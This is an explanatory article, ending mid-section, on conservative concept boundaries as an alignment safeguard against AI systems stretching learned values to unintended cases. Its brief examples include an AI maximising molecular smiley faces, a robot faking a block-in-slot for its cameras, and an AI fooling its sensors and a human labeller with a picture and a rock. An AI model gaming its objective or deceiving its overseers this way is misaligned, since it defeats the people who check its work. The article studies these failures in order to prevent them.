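# Conservative concept boundaries: limiting an AI's values to clear cases

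## How a learned value can be stretched to cases it was never meant for

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. One safeguard proposed in this field, for systems that learn values from examples, is a conservative concept boundary. Developers often cannot write down exactly what they mean by a "safe meal" or an "authorised" payment, but they can show a system instances that people have labelled and let it work out the category. A learned category that a system uses to judge outcomes or actions is a value concept. The system will eventually meet a case its examples did not settle, and it may apply the concept anyway. If the people who provided the examples would reject how it applied the concept, the result is a mis-extension. The safeguard would have the system accept only what closely resembles clear positive examples, and otherwise hold back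 or ask.

### From examples to a category

Most systems that learn this way are neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a score for each label, such as "smile" and "not a smile". During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the labels people gave and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network reproduces nearly all the labels. The finished function also gives a score for any other input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set.

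The labels fix the function's output only on the training examples. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues took the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, then trained networks on 64 of them and tested the networks on the other 64. Since the test strings can carry any combination of labels, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked one of those functions at random would do no better on the test than guessing. The number of possible functions is far larger for realistic inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* that a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and that the number of ways to sort those forms into instances and non-instances of a concept is 2 to the power of that number.

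Networks do far better than chance because training favours some functions over others. When Mingard and colleagues set the parameters at random, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. This bias towards simple functions persists through training and usually helps. When the team chose starting values that weakened it, the networks generalised much worse on simple targets. But with the normal, strong bias, the function that training reached most often was usually simpler than the one that had generated the labels.

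That is harmless when the simpler rule and the intended rule agree on everything that matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, discuss a standard case where they do not. A network has to sort pictures of birds into water birds and land birds, and most of the water birds appear against water. The background is easier to pick up than beaks and feet, so the network may learn the background. Marty and colleagues model learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost

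L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. If the reliable rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves a fifth of a bit per picture, it wins only beyond 5,000 pictures. In tests on handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut and shape as the reliable clue, real networks moved from one feature to another along the path the model predicts.

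More data can therefore eliminate a shortcut, but only if the shortcut fits some of that data worse than the intended rule does. If both rules fit every training example equally well, D is the same for both, the saving per example is zero, and the learner ends up with the simpler rule however large N becomes.

In technical terms, cases are "of the same kind" if they come from the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations from which the examples were drawn. Statistical theory guarantees, roughly, that a classifier that does well on a large random sample will do well on further cases from the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover cases from a different distribution. *Conservative classifiers*, a technical post from October 2015, describes a hypothetical system that has learned moral judgement from ordinary moral problems and then has to decide whether to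 tile the universe with tiny smiley faces.

### The smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

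*Magical Categories* describes an AI trained on three smiles as positive examples and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Many rules separate the two groups. One requires a living human face, while a simpler one might require little more than an upturned curve in the right place. Both fit every label the AI ever received, so the data don't favour the one its makers had in mind. Later the AI, now far more capable, comes across a molecular smiley face, which counts as a smile under the simpler rule but not under the other.

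Accepting the molecular face is a false positive because the people who gave the examples would not count it as an instance, even though the AI has classified it correctly by its own rule. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, the page on which Yudkowsky set out the safeguard, stresses in its comments that training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. The AI then lacks the information it needs to work out what people meant.

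The danger arises when an AI searches for things that satisfy its concept, or tries to make them. A program that only sorted holiday photographs might never encounter a molecular smiley face. Optimization pressure is a measure of how hard the AI searches, such as the number of candidates it compares. Designers of chess programs reduce it by limiting how many moves ahead the program searches, so that human players have a chance. Suppose that one in a million of the things a concept admits is a false positive. A system that compares a hundred candidates will almost never encounter one, but a system that compares a billion will encounter about a thousand. If those score higher than the genuine cases, the system will choose one of them.

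A given quantity of matter yields far more molecular smiley faces than human ones, so a system that maximises the number of smiles scores highest by making them tiny. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, he writes, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The simple smile rule constrains shape, but not size, material, or whether the smile belongs to a person.

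Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that this scenario is absurd, because even basic networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, yet Yudkowsky's story needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to see the difference. Yudkowsky replied that seeing a difference does not settle whether something should count as a smile. The smile of someone with burns to half the face is also unusual, and it should count. If the task were to sort paintings, the Mona Lisa would count as smiling although she is only paint. Hibbard is right about molecular smileys, since anyone can add them to the negative examples. But people can add only the cases they have thought of, and the worry extends to all the others.

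Some of those cases would puzzle people as well. *Magical Categories* gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, still breathing with much of the brain gone, so the considerations that matter in her case had no influence on the labels. The people who gave the examples would themselves have had to work through a moral argument before they could answer.

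### When the picture of the world changes

A learned concept may also stop applying, even to familiar things, when the AI's general understanding of the world changes. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. Its goal no longer assigns a value to the states in its new model of the world.

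The agent has to translate the goal before it can plan, and the old definition does not determine the translation. De Blanc gives a very simple example in which an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. Presumably it should walk to the new end, but one could argue, with some stretching, for the fourth position, which is as far from the left-hand end as the old goal was. People settle such questions without noticing. An AI needs a procedure for settling them, and a procedure that produces a translation its makers would reject leads to a mis-extension, as the smile rule does.

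Such crises may affect most of what people care about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, remarks that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level descriptions, such as those that mention tables and chairs. A better theory of physics need not include any of the things humans value.

### Why the mistake gives no warning

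A person usually hesitates over a borderline case, but an ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 100 per cent among its labels, and it has no label for inputs that its training examples leave unclear. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016, gives the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of house cats and dogs. Nothing in those pictures implies that wild cats are cats. The classifier ought to report that a wild cat is an ambiguous case, but it will return "cat" or "not a cat" with a percentage attached.

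The percentage is a poor guide because it depends on where the input falls relative to the boundary that training happened to produce, and an input can lie far inside that boundary while resembling no example. In a 2014 experiment described in the same talk, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a network had correctly labelled a panda with 57 per cent confidence. After they made a tiny change to the image, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. They constructed the change on purpose, so the result does not show how often such errors arise by themselves, but it does show that a network's confidence can rise sharply as its answer goes from right to wrong.

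Testing before release does not reliably catch the problem either. Machine-learning researchers tell a story, perhaps apocryphal, about a network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The researchers held back half of their 200 photographs for testing, and the trained network classified all 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The held-back photographs had the same flaw, so they did not expose the mistake. Yudkowsky never managed to trace the story's source. A better-attested example comes from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. It relied on the size of the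 bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was prepared.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same weakness in working systems, including those for medical imaging and predicting clinical risk. One training procedure could produce many models that behaved very differently in use but scored equally well on held-out test data, so a developer could not tell them apart from test scores alone.

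An error in a value concept can also go unnoticed because the AI isn't yet capable enough to act on it. While the smile-seeking AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it will look like a success. It can make molecular smiles only once it becomes more capable.

### The failure in question, and the proposal

In a mis-extension, the examples are good and the system acts on the value it learned, but it applies that value too broadly. Learned values can also go wrong in ways that a tighter boundary does not fix. The examples may be bad because careless labellers marked forced grins as happiness, or because developers collected smiles when they cared about happiness. Yudkowsky also raised this problem against Hibbard, arguing that an AI with a flawless concept of the human smile might wire everyone's face into a permanent one. A conservative version of that concept would still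 be a concept of smiles. Or a system may learn the value correctly but not act on it, as when a kitchen robot rightly classifies a dish as unsafe but serves it because its training rewarded speed. Redrawing the concept's boundary would not change that behaviour.

The proposed remedy is to apply the learned value to fewer cases. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of July 2016, explains the idea with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must consider whether the cat is food. One approach is for the robot to notice that its examples don't settle the question, and ask. A robot with a conservative concept of food instead assumes that cats are not food, because a cook that underestimates how many things are edible does less harm than one that overestimates it. Other researchers want AI systems to extend their concepts deliberately, as physicists extended "mass" to special relativity.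 AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses this plan.

The idea took shape over less than a year. *Conservative classifiers* had already described a system that answers a question or aborts, depending on how far the question is from its training data. Yudkowsky then gave the idea its present name and form on a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. The page is undated, but Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, quoted it in a comment of 19 March (Christiano 2016). Christiano was unconvinced that the idea needed separate work. He argued that if people could build a good enough judge of the AI's results, and the concept of a clear-cut instance were easy to learn, an ordinary learner would find that concept by itself, because acting on it would earn high reward.

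The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind much of this early work, reported in its *May 2016 Newsletter* (2016) that half its team would turn to machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published the resulting agenda in July and listed conservative concepts among eight open problems. The Arbital page presents the idea as only one of several components for an AI that carries out limited tasks, and MIRI conceded in its announcement that nobody yet knew how to formalise the robot's reasoning about the cat.

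## What makes a concept conservative

A cautious cooking robot needs a rule for choosing one concept from the many that fit its examples. Arbital illustrates the choice with an unstated category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest category that fits is "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" fits too, but it just lists the examples, so it doesn't help anyone find another member. "All odd numbers from 3 to 19" and the slightly more complicated but narrower "all primes from 3 to 19" fall between these extremes.

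A conservative concept belongs in this middle ground. It fits the positive examples, is reasonably simple, and admits few other cases. The last two requirements conflict because a rule usually needs more clauses to exclude more cases. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of research questions, calls for a boundary that is "relatively simple" and admits as few things as possible, but it does not specify how many cases an additional clause must exclude to be justified.

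### Burritos and screwdrivers

The standard test case is the burrito problem. An AI sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its concept of a burrito must be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its exact arrangement of molecules, and narrow enough to exclude one that contains botulinum toxin. If none of the five negative examples was poisonous, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poisonous burritos.

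Developers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and label it negative. The AI might still accept one laced with ricin, and after a ricin example it might accept one with radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would exclude all poisons, including ones the developers have never heard of, because none of the five good burritos contains any. Collecting more examples is a weak substitute. *Communicating concepts in value learning* argues that an AI with superhuman engineering ability would probably still fail after seeing millions of acceptable burritos and millions of unacceptable objects, because the examples cannot cover most of what it could build.

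Taylor and colleagues use screwdrivers to show that a concept can also be too small. An AI studies 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must then make a fairly average screwdriver. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper to produce. The smallest concept includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers the AI scanned. The AI cannot copy any of them as precisely as it scanned them, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver. Even under a slightly looser standard, that new screwdrivers be statistically indistinguishable from the old ones, the AI could fail for a reason as trivial as not having the same shades of paint.

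A concept that fits its examples very tightly also treats their accidental features as requirements. Stuart Armstrong's *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) gives a deliberately contrived example. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon in all food while an AI collects examples of burritos, so the AI learns that level as a feature of burritos. By the time it starts cooking, the excess has faded and no ordinary burrito qualifies. If bits of tin foil had also found their way into some of the examples, the AI would tolerate varying amounts of metal. It could then accept a burrito full of tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon, while still rejecting a normal one.

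### Three exact versions

One way to make the idea precise is to fix a family of allowed concepts in advance and pick the smallest one that contains all the positive examples. In the textbook case, the family is all rectangles with sides parallel to the axes of a chart. Suppose each point on the chart is a burrito, plotted by weight and temperature. The learner draws the tightest rectangle around the good burritos. If the true concept is also a rectangle in the family, it contains all those points, so it contains the tightest rectangle too. The learner therefore never accepts a false positive, and it needs no negative examples.

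The learner errs only by rejecting genuine burritos that lie between the two rectangles. The gap between the rectangles consists of four strips, one along each side. If a strip contains 1.25 per cent of genuine burritos, the probability that 351 random examples all fall outside it is 0.9875^351, or about 1.2 per cent. The probability that this happens for at least one of the four strips is below 5 per cent. So after 351 examples, the learner has at least a 95 per cent chance of rejecting no more than 5 per cent of genuine burritos.

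The smallest concept that fits the examples depends on which family of concepts is allowed. For Arbital's four positive examples, it is the odd numbers from 3 to 19 if the family is ranges of odd numbers, the primes from 3 to 19 if the family is ranges of primes, and just the four examples if any set of numbers is allowed. Some families have no smallest concept that fits. If each allowed concept is the region on one side of a straight line, the learner can tilt the line around the examples in many ways, and none of the resulting regions lies inside all the others.

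Requiring unanimity avoids that difficulty. The learner keeps every plausible rule that fits the examples and accepts a case only if all those rules accept it. Taylor and colleagues suggest this as a possible definition of a conservative concept, as the set of unambiguously positive instances. With rectangles, it gives the same answer as the first version, because the tightest rectangle is the area that all fitting rectangles share. Unanimity also separates two kinds of refusal. If every rule rejects a case, the AI can say no, but if only some rules reject it, the case is an edge case and the AI can ask about it.

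The third version weighs the rules by probability. Psychologists use it to model how people learn a category from a few examples, and they call its central idea the size principle. Suppose the examples are random draws from the true category. If that category is h and has |h| members, each member has a probability of 1/|h| of being drawn, and the probability of any particular sequence of n examples is

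(1/|h|)^n.

This is the likelihood of h. It is zero if h leaves out one of the examples. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which is how plausible h was before the examples arrived, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each example that falls inside both a narrow category and a broad one makes the narrow one more probable relative to the broad one. For example, if the category were all odd numbers up to 100, it would be quite a coincidence if four random draws were all below 20.

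### Working through the numbers

Among four candidate rules, the simpler ones have higher priors. The negative examples 4, 14 and 28 eliminate none of the rules, because no rule includes any of them.

| Rule | Members | Prior | Likelihood of 3, 5, 13, 19 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.00000016 | 0.001 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.00015 | 0.366 |
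| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.149 | 0.00042 | 0.596 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.0039 | 0.038 |

The probability that a new number belongs is the sum of the probabilities of the rules that contain it. The number 17 is in the first three rules, so its probability is about 0.96. The number 9 is odd but not prime, and its probability is about 0.37. Only the broadest rule contains 21, so its probability is about 0.001. An AI that accepted anything above 0.95 would add 7, 11 and 17 to the examples, making its concept the primes from 3 to 19.

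Requiring the same four rules to agree gives a different result, because the last rule, the exact list, rejects everything except the examples, so no new number can ever be accepted. The size principle avoids this only because the exact list had a prior of 0.001. If that prior had been 0.1, with the difference taken from the prior for the odd numbers up to 100, the probability for 17 would have been about 0.20. Much of the caution that seems learned from the data therefore comes from the choice of prior.

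The assumption about random draws matters just as much. In Arbital's story, the questioner picks the numbers first and then hears whether they belong. All four rules predict those answers perfectly, so each has a likelihood of 1 and the probabilities stay at their priors. The probability of belonging is then 0.999 for 17, 0.85 for 9 and 0.6 for 21, so the concept is not narrow. In a 2015 post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor considers searching for a simple set of good burritos and treating the training burritos as uniform draws from it, but judges that sampling assumption too strong.

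Counting whole numbers up to 100 is straightforward, but Taylor also points out that "size" becomes awkward for physical objects. Counting the members of a set of burritos means counting arrangements of atoms, and orderly burritos have far fewer possible arrangements than ordinary warm, messy ones. A learner that tries to keep its set small can therefore include the orderly kinds while barely increasing the set's size, even though people wouldn't want to eat them.

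Even with a good prior, the object most likely to be a burrito may not be a typical one. In the comments on Arbital's list of open problems, one participant proposed that the AI should consider everything "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to qualify. The reply described an AI that has seen fresh burritos labelled positive and stale ones labelled negative. It might make a burrito as far from stale as possible, much fresher than any it had seen. One of its rules might happen to exclude burritos that are too fresh, but nothing guarantees that.

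### Classifiers that never make a mistake

Learning theorists studied unanimity long before anyone proposed it for AI values. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) called a learner reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only for instances of the concept and "no" only for non-instances. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this standard, so they also required that, with high probability, the program output "I don't know" for no more than a small, chosen fraction of cases.

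Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit and answers only where they agree. For a complicated concept the list would be unmanageable, so a teacher breaks the concept into simple parts and teaches one part at a time. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax definition of a dependent. The learner first learns "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and later combines them. When asked about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors are all dead, it can say "I don't know" instead of guessing. It can also work out which part caused the doubt and request more examples of that part.

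The proof assumes correct labels and a true formula that is on the list from the start. It also assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution, but only the guarantee of usefulness depends on this. Many strange cases could make the program answer "I don't know" constantly without making it give a wrong answer. This matters for an AI that builds new things, because its own actions change which cases it encounters.

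El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how much coverage, meaning the share of cases that get a verdict, such a classifier can achieve. Under the same two assumptions about the labels and the true rule, they proved that no other method that is certain to avoid errors can cover more than unanimity does. For a finite family of |F| rules and m random examples, coverage is at least

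1 − (|F| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability 1 − δ, provided that there are at least as many possible cases as rules. The idea behind the proof is that if the surviving rules disagreed about a large share of cases, a random example would probably have landed among those cases and eliminated some of the rules.

A learner that must never be wrong can need many examples before it covers most cases. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees coverage of only 30 per cent. With 10,000 examples, it guarantees 93 per cent. An ordinary learner that always answers, using any rule that fits, would be wrong on at most about 1 per cent of cases after the first 1,000 examples. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, whereas requiring unanimity can take a number of examples proportional to the number of rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed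 that, for some families of rules, no guarantee can be better by more than a constant factor.

For infinite families of rules, coverage can drop to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, where the rules are all the straight lines that could separate the arcs. However many points the learner has seen, a new point on an arc lies slightly beyond the straight segment between its nearest neighbours, so some line that fits all the examples separates it from the examples on that arc. The classifier avoids errors only by never answering. This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener get useful coverage for straight-line rules when the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

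Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) applied unanimity to language in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. Their system translates questions about American geography into database queries. It considers every way of mapping words to query terms that fits its training examples, and answers only if all the mappings give the same result. There are infinitely many mappings, but the team proved that comparing two suitably random ones is enough, with probability 1. The system can answer questions it has never seen. From "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the first from the second and adding the third. A system that requires unanimity can therefore sometimes go beyond near-copies of its examples. How far it can safely generalize depends on the structure of the family of mappings, which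 here assumes that each word contributes its own terms to the query.

If the family contains the true mapping, even an adversary who chooses the inputs can only make the system answer less often. If the developers know an upper limit on the number of wrong labels, the system can handle them by keeping every mapping that would fit after that many corrections, though it then abstains more often. On a standard set of 880 questions, 600 of them for training, the system made no errors on the test questions and recovered 59 per cent of the full queries. The best conventional system reached 91.1 per cent for both precision and recall. Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are false for real questions, so the theorem did not guarantee the lack of errors, which is an encouraging result on one dataset.

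Two variations relax the setting. In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Taylor and colleagues discuss, a person supplies the label whenever the learner abstains, and theorists look for methods that limit these requests. As of 2016, efficient methods existed only for simple families of rules. *Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, drops the assumption that some rule in the family is perfect. Under certain conditions, their classifier can match the best available rule wherever it answers, though the computation is hard and that rule may still be wrong about some cases, such as a poisoned burrito.

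All these results face the difficulty that the exact list caused in the number example. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes a family that contains the correct rule and many variants that each differ from it in one case. Each question can eliminate at most one variant, so until the learner has asked about a case, the surviving rules are not unanimous about it. The family of all computer programs has this property, and so does the set of all 2^64 functions that fit the training strings in Mingard and colleagues' experiment. Exactly half of those functions give a 1 for any given test string, so a learner that required unanimity would never answer.

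Developers can remove the odd variants as implausible, for instance because they take longer to describe. But the guarantee against error holds only if the true rule remains in the family. In the number example, removing the exact list allows unanimity to accept 7, 11 and 17, which is a mistake if the person had the list in mind. A larger family gives more protection against error, but its members agree on fewer cases. One commenter on the post suspected that the choice of family was "doing a huge amount of the work", and the mathematics supports this.

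### Why a heavy penalty on false positives is not enough

Ordinary machine learning already has a way to make classifiers reluctant to say yes. In the discussion below Arbital's page, a commenter suggested that a conservative concept might be no more than a simple classifier trained to minimise

loss = 100(1 − λ) × FP + (1 − λ) × FN + λ × R.

FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, R measures how complicated the rule is, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity matters. Wrongly accepting something carries a hundred times the penalty of wrongly rejecting it.

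The learner can measure false positives and false negatives only on labelled examples. "All odd numbers" classifies all seven of Arbital's numbers correctly, so its only penalty is for complexity. The narrower rules also make no errors, but they are more complicated, so they score worse. Raising the penalty for false positives from 100 to a million changes nothing, because there are none to penalize. That penalty matters when no simple rule fits all the labels, since the learner then favours rules that reject doubtful cases. But it cannot make the learner exclude poison if no labelled example was poisonous.

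The size principle, by contrast, puts a cost on every case a rule admits, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Taking logarithms turns the earlier calculation into a cost in bits:

log₂(1/prior) + n × log₂|h|.

The first term corresponds to R, and the second grows with the size of the set. After four examples, the total is 23.3 bits for the odd numbers up to 100, 14.7 for the odd numbers from 3 to 19, 14.0 for the primes and 18.0 for the exact list. The primes have the lowest total, even though all four rules fit the examples.

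Yudkowsky objected to the summary "a classifier that avoids false positives" because every classifier is meant to do that, so a proposal has to explain how. Developers can heavily penalise mistakes they know how to recognise, but he was concerned about ambiguities that nobody has noticed. For those, he wanted the AI to keep very close to the positive examples. Defining "close" is a separate problem.

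A penalty could work if the AI had the capable judge Christiano had in mind, since the judge would supply the missing negative labels. Yudkowsky answered that such a judge would have to recognise every poison, including ones its builders had never heard of, and that generalising cautiously from sample burritos looked much easier. Christiano thought the judge might need only modestly more power than the burrito maker. If it checked just 1 per cent of the burritos, it could use 50 times as many resources on each as the maker did. He still described finding a strategy that let the judge win as the biggest open problem in his approach.

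### A boundary around causes, not sensor data

A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph, so a concept defined by images can include both, however narrow it is. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of the sensor data, in this case the burritos themselves as the AI's model of the world represents them.

The comments on Arbital's list of open problems include a small real example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, then to bring about what it recognised. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The team apparently fixed the problem by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints, which distinguished the two situations. A more capable system might still find a position that looked right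 in both the camera and joint data.

An AI that models the causes behind its examples must still determine which cause the examples are about. Arbital describes one user who holds strawberries and other objects up to a camera while a second user presses a button for each strawberry. Both "strawberries" and "whatever makes the second user press the button" fit the data perfectly. An AI that learned the second concept might study that user's psychology and look for other ways to get the button pressed. Arbital suggests requiring a direct relation between the object and the button signal, one that does not pass through the second user.

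Taylor and colleagues sketch a way for an AI to learn about the world behind its sensors. In their example, an AI has to put a sandwich in a room, and it learns from a camera, a set of scales and a person with a button. It could instead place a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scales, and trick the person. To tell the two situations apart, the AI would compress its model of the world into a few features chosen to predict what it will observe next. These features would differ between a real sandwich and a picture of one, because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

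The method fails if the AI feeds its own sensors a complete virtual world in which every later observation matches a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring the features to change slowly. Just before it entered the virtual world, the AI could still have looked and found no sandwich, so under this requirement its features could not jump straight to "sandwich" afterwards. They present this as a research direction that still needs to be formalized and tested. In the screwdriver example, they avoid the problem by assuming that the AI has detailed three-dimensional scans of every object.

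### Whether there is one thing to define

Even with complete scans and honest labels, the three formal versions can disagree. From the same four numbers, the size principle with a threshold of 0.95 gives the primes from 3 to 19, unanimity gives only the examples, and the smallest member of a family gives a result that varies with the family. Each matches part of the intuition about a sensible middle ground, and each depends on a family or a prior that somebody has to choose. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was not yet clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept. They also doubted whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world as gold does, rather than a label for loosely related things that people find sensible.

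## What counts as close to a clear example

A conservative boundary admits only what lies close to clear examples, so the AI needs a way to measure closeness. If only a measure designed with poison in mind would separate a poisoned burrito from a safe one, the AI needs some of the knowledge that the boundary was meant to make unnecessary.

### Safe in a similar situation

The most exact version of the idea that safety carries over between similar cases comes from Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Their assumption, which they call local generalization, is that if the mentor's action was safe in a similar situation, it is probably safe in this one. Let m(s) be the action the mentor would take in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any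 irreparable harm, when the agent takes action a in s. Local generalization holds if there is a number L such that, for any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the change in safety when an agent in s does what the mentor would do in s′. The right side is L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and the nearest situation the mentor has dealt with is 0.02 away, copying the mentor's action lowers safety by at most 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. At a distance of 10, the right side reaches 1, so the inequality no longer rules out guaranteed catastrophe.

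Each situation here is a list of numbers, called an encoding, and the distance between two situations is the straight-line distance between their lists. The agent has to find the distance from its current situation to the nearest one in which it consulted the mentor. In the help-seeking algorithms built on this assumption, the agent consults the mentor again when that distance is too large.

A medical example in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the encoding. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer if they have the same density and location, but the risk might rise abruptly for any spot over 3 mm. Suppose that leaving the spot alone is right at 3 mm, but that just above 3 mm it avoids catastrophe with probability 0.60, compared with 0.99 for treatment.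 At 3.1 mm, copying the decision to leave the spot alone loses 0.39 over a distance of 0.1 mm, so L must be at least 3.9 per millimetre. At 3.001 mm, L must be at least 390. The required value keeps growing as spots get closer to the threshold, so no value of L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues reply that a more nuanced encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar.

That makes the inequality hold, but whoever builds the encoding must know that something changes at 3 mm. An encoding that satisfies the inequality always exists. It is enough to place any two situations in which the mentor would act differently at least 1/L apart, because the left side never exceeds 1 and is zero when the mentor would act the same way in both. But such an encoding contains the mentor's answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, as long as it can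 measure the distance to the nearest familiar situation. The later paper calls measuring this distance "far from trivial", though easier than constructing the encoding, in the way that seeing that two faces are alike is easier than listing the features that make them so. But to measure distance reliably, the agent must still be sensitive to whatever the right answer depends on.

Plaut and colleagues proved that if this assumption fails, no agent can guarantee avoiding catastrophe without constant supervision, even if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough for ordinary learning methods. A commenter on *Distance Functions Are Hard*, a LessWrong forum post, takes the pessimistic view that a good distance is not much easier to specify than a good objective, but grants that machine learning has done well by choosing a distance and training a model on it.

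### Asking people how similar two cases are

Another way to measure distance is to ask people how similar two cases are. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or weight, so that similar things lie close together. The philosopher Martin Peterson built a theory of moral principles on this idea, and he and Gärdenfors have proposed measuring an AI's alignment by distance from paradigm cases, the most typical cases for a principle.

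Kristin Shrader-Frechette describes Peterson's method in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People start with cases they feel able to judge and rate how morally similar the cases are on a scale from 0 to 7. The ratings determine where each case lies in a "moral space". A principle's paradigm case lies at the average position of the cases that fall under the principle, and a new case is judged by the principle whose paradigm case is nearest.

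Suppose cases vary along a single dimension, with those for one principle at 1, 2 and 3 and those for another at 8, 9 and 10. The paradigm cases are then at 2 and 9. A new case at 5 falls under the first principle, because it is 3 away from the first paradigm case and 4 away from the second. A case at 100 falls under the second principle, although it is 90 away from the nearest judged case. Choosing the nearest paradigm case therefore isn't conservative by itself. An AI would also need a maximum distance beyond which it declines to judge.

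Shrader-Frechette objects that Peterson doesn't specify the dimensions in advance. One person may rate two cases by how catastrophic their consequences are and another by how fair they are, so their ratings measure different things under the same name. An AI must also predict how people would rate the new cases it encounters, because nobody has rated them yet, so "morally similar" becomes another learned concept that it can apply wrongly to new cases. The method does at least make clear where the values enter, since the distances are moral judgements from the start, but people can rate only the differences they notice.

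### The mirrored dog

One thought experiment about whether an AI could learn human concepts safely from simple cases involves a robotic surgeon considering a plan to turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's body would work perfectly, but many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog would starve because it could not digest food made of the usual ones. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would think the surgery had gone well, and even an autopsy would seem to show healthy organs.

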